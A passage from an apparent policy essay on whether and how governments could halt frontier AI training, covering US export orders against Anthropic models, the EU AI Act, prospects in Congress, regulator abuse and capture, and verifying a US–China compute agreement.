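CFCs were an easier problem than AI, though. A tonne of a given CFC does a known amount of damage, so using fewer tonnes reduces the harm, and no measurement of AI tracks harm nearly that well. Companies could also develop substitutes, and no country feared that its rival would gain a military advantage by producing more CFCs. Evidence about the ozone layer arrived over years, while the damage was still slow enough to reverse.

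Outsiders could also detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere, which would not reveal a secret training run. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the rise to eastern China.

### What American and European law already allows

CNA noted that Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, so no American statute was written to let the government halt frontier training. The government has nonetheless taken two models offline. On 12 June, the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The order covered foreign staff as well as customers, and Anthropic suspended both models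 worldwide in response, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026).

The order shows how quickly the executive can act under a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. But it controlled who could use the models, not whether Anthropic could train the next one, and a court might well refuse to extend export law to training. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on the release of future models. Nobody had published a standard for Anthropic to meet, so another company could learn little from the case about what would get its own model suspended.

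Most other federal policy is voluntary. Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that encouraged companies to share models with the government a month before release, according to SiliconANGLE. On 29 September, he and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and it doesn't give anyone the power to stop a training run.

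The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a clearer power. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and, if it has serious and well-founded concerns about systemic risk, require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission bears the burden of proof.

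This power covers the European market, which is large enough that no developer would give it up lightly. But it would do little to limit how companies use their models internally elsewhere. An American company could keep a model out of Europe and still use it in California to build the next one.

### The prospects in Congress

In *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in September that AI executives' sudden agreement had not spread to lawmakers. The Senate Commerce Committee was holding bipartisan talks, which OpenAI supported. Anthropic, many Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself.

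November's midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. Lawmakers and their aides are planning many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Not all of these would slow frontier development. Some are about data centres, and McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, quotes a New York congresswoman whose priority is how companies use people's data. The title of Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) suggests that by December the party was also turning to the most serious dangers.

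Trump can veto any of these bills. He has dismissed the calls for a slowdown as the work of "negative forces" and argues that regulation could cost the United States its lead over China. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each house, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so an override would need many Republican votes. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes, and Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, who thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may cooperate. Sanders thinks Trump might be persuaded, because "he changes his mind every day".

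Congress could attach a measure to a bill the president wants, such as the annual defence bill, but that might not prevent a veto. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, though Congress overrode him within ten days.

If the president blocks every AI bill, federal law might not change until after he leaves office in January 2029. Anyone who expects AI to automate its own research in 2027 should therefore give more weight to what states, the EU and the companies can do without Congress. A state law can impose real duties on developers, and most of the leading developers are in California. Amodei opposes letting a federal bill weaken such laws, although Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some of them.

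### Abuse and capture

The strongest objection to giving officials the power to halt AI is that they may use it for the wrong reasons. That fear is reasonable in 2026. Three months before the export order, the defence secretary had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation normally reserved for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. A federal judge later suspended the designation. Anthropic said the export order rested on a misunderstanding of how easily users could get round Fable 5's safeguards. The order may have been justified, but a government in open conflict with a company should not be the only judge of whether that company's product is too dangerous.

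The government also decided who would get the models back first. Altman supported thorough safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. At the government's request, his own company had just limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners.

A law's design can reduce this danger. AI Futures Project points out that a limit on computing power applies to all frontier companies equally, so a government can't use it to punish a company it dislikes. A regime based on judgements of risk is much easier to misuse. The group still thinks such a regime would be better if it were run well. That may be right, but the people who write a law can't choose who will run it ten years later.

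Courts offer another protection but slow the process down. American judges already deal with this problem in other emergencies by issuing temporary restraining orders before hearing the other side. These orders normally expire after 14 days unless the judge extends them. A halt could work the same way. The agency would stop the training run at once, publish its reasons as far as security allowed, and have two weeks to convince a judge. A mistaken or malicious halt would delay the company by two weeks, about as long as Anthropic's voluntary waiting period.

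The opposite danger is capture, in which the regulator becomes too friendly to the companies. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay the evaluators who assess them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That condition is too weak, because an evaluator who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

There is good evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked makes their reports more honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) in which some factories got randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund, and inspectors rechecked some readings. Those auditors reported much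 more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. AI evaluators are far scarcer than pollution auditors and their results are harder to recheck, but a legislature could copy the random assignment and the central fund immediately.

The government can intervene even if legislators refuse to create a power to halt. An administration that opposed regulation issued the June order under an export law. Without a narrow power to halt and a published standard for using it, the government may well issue more improvised orders of this kind.

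### What an agreement with China would have to verify

A national law can slow only the companies it reaches. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could help in a crisis but doesn't limit anything. For an agreement to slow development, each country would need to know how many AI chips the other has, where they are and what they are being used for.

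A high limit on training is much easier to verify than a low one. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 100,000 such chips for about 29 days. Together with their cooling they would draw well over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, and satellites can find data centres of that size. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, where MIRI's ban would begin, would need only 1,000 chips for the same 29 days, and these would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

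MIRI's draft treaty therefore depends on tracking chips. Countries would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at the same speed, so undeclared clusters below that size wouldn't matter much. Governments would still have to find the chips that companies have already bought or smuggled.

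Checking what a declared chip is doing is harder, because neither country wants the other's inspectors to read its models. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of the run to check that the record matched the fingerprints. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues add monitoring devices attached to the chips and protection for whistleblowers. They think several largely independent methods could eventually give governments confidence that others were complying, but engineers have yet to build or seriously test much of the technology.

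The kind of slowdown also affects what inspectors need to see. They could verify a complete halt to training by checking that the chips were idle or only serving customers. To verify Amodei's waiting period, they would have to know which model a Chinese company's researchers were using to write their code that week. That would require foreign evaluators inside Chinese companies and Chinese evaluators inside American ones, which neither government is likely to accept soon. A rule that works well in one country's law may therefore be a poor choice for a treaty. The two countries could more easily agree on a cruder limit, such as a cap on the size of training runs.

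Such an agreement would also need the support of a president who doesn't want a slowdown, and a formal treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate. The verification technology takes years to develop, but developing it doesn't commit anyone to using it. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support this kind of preparation, and the government could start before deciding when or whether to slow down.
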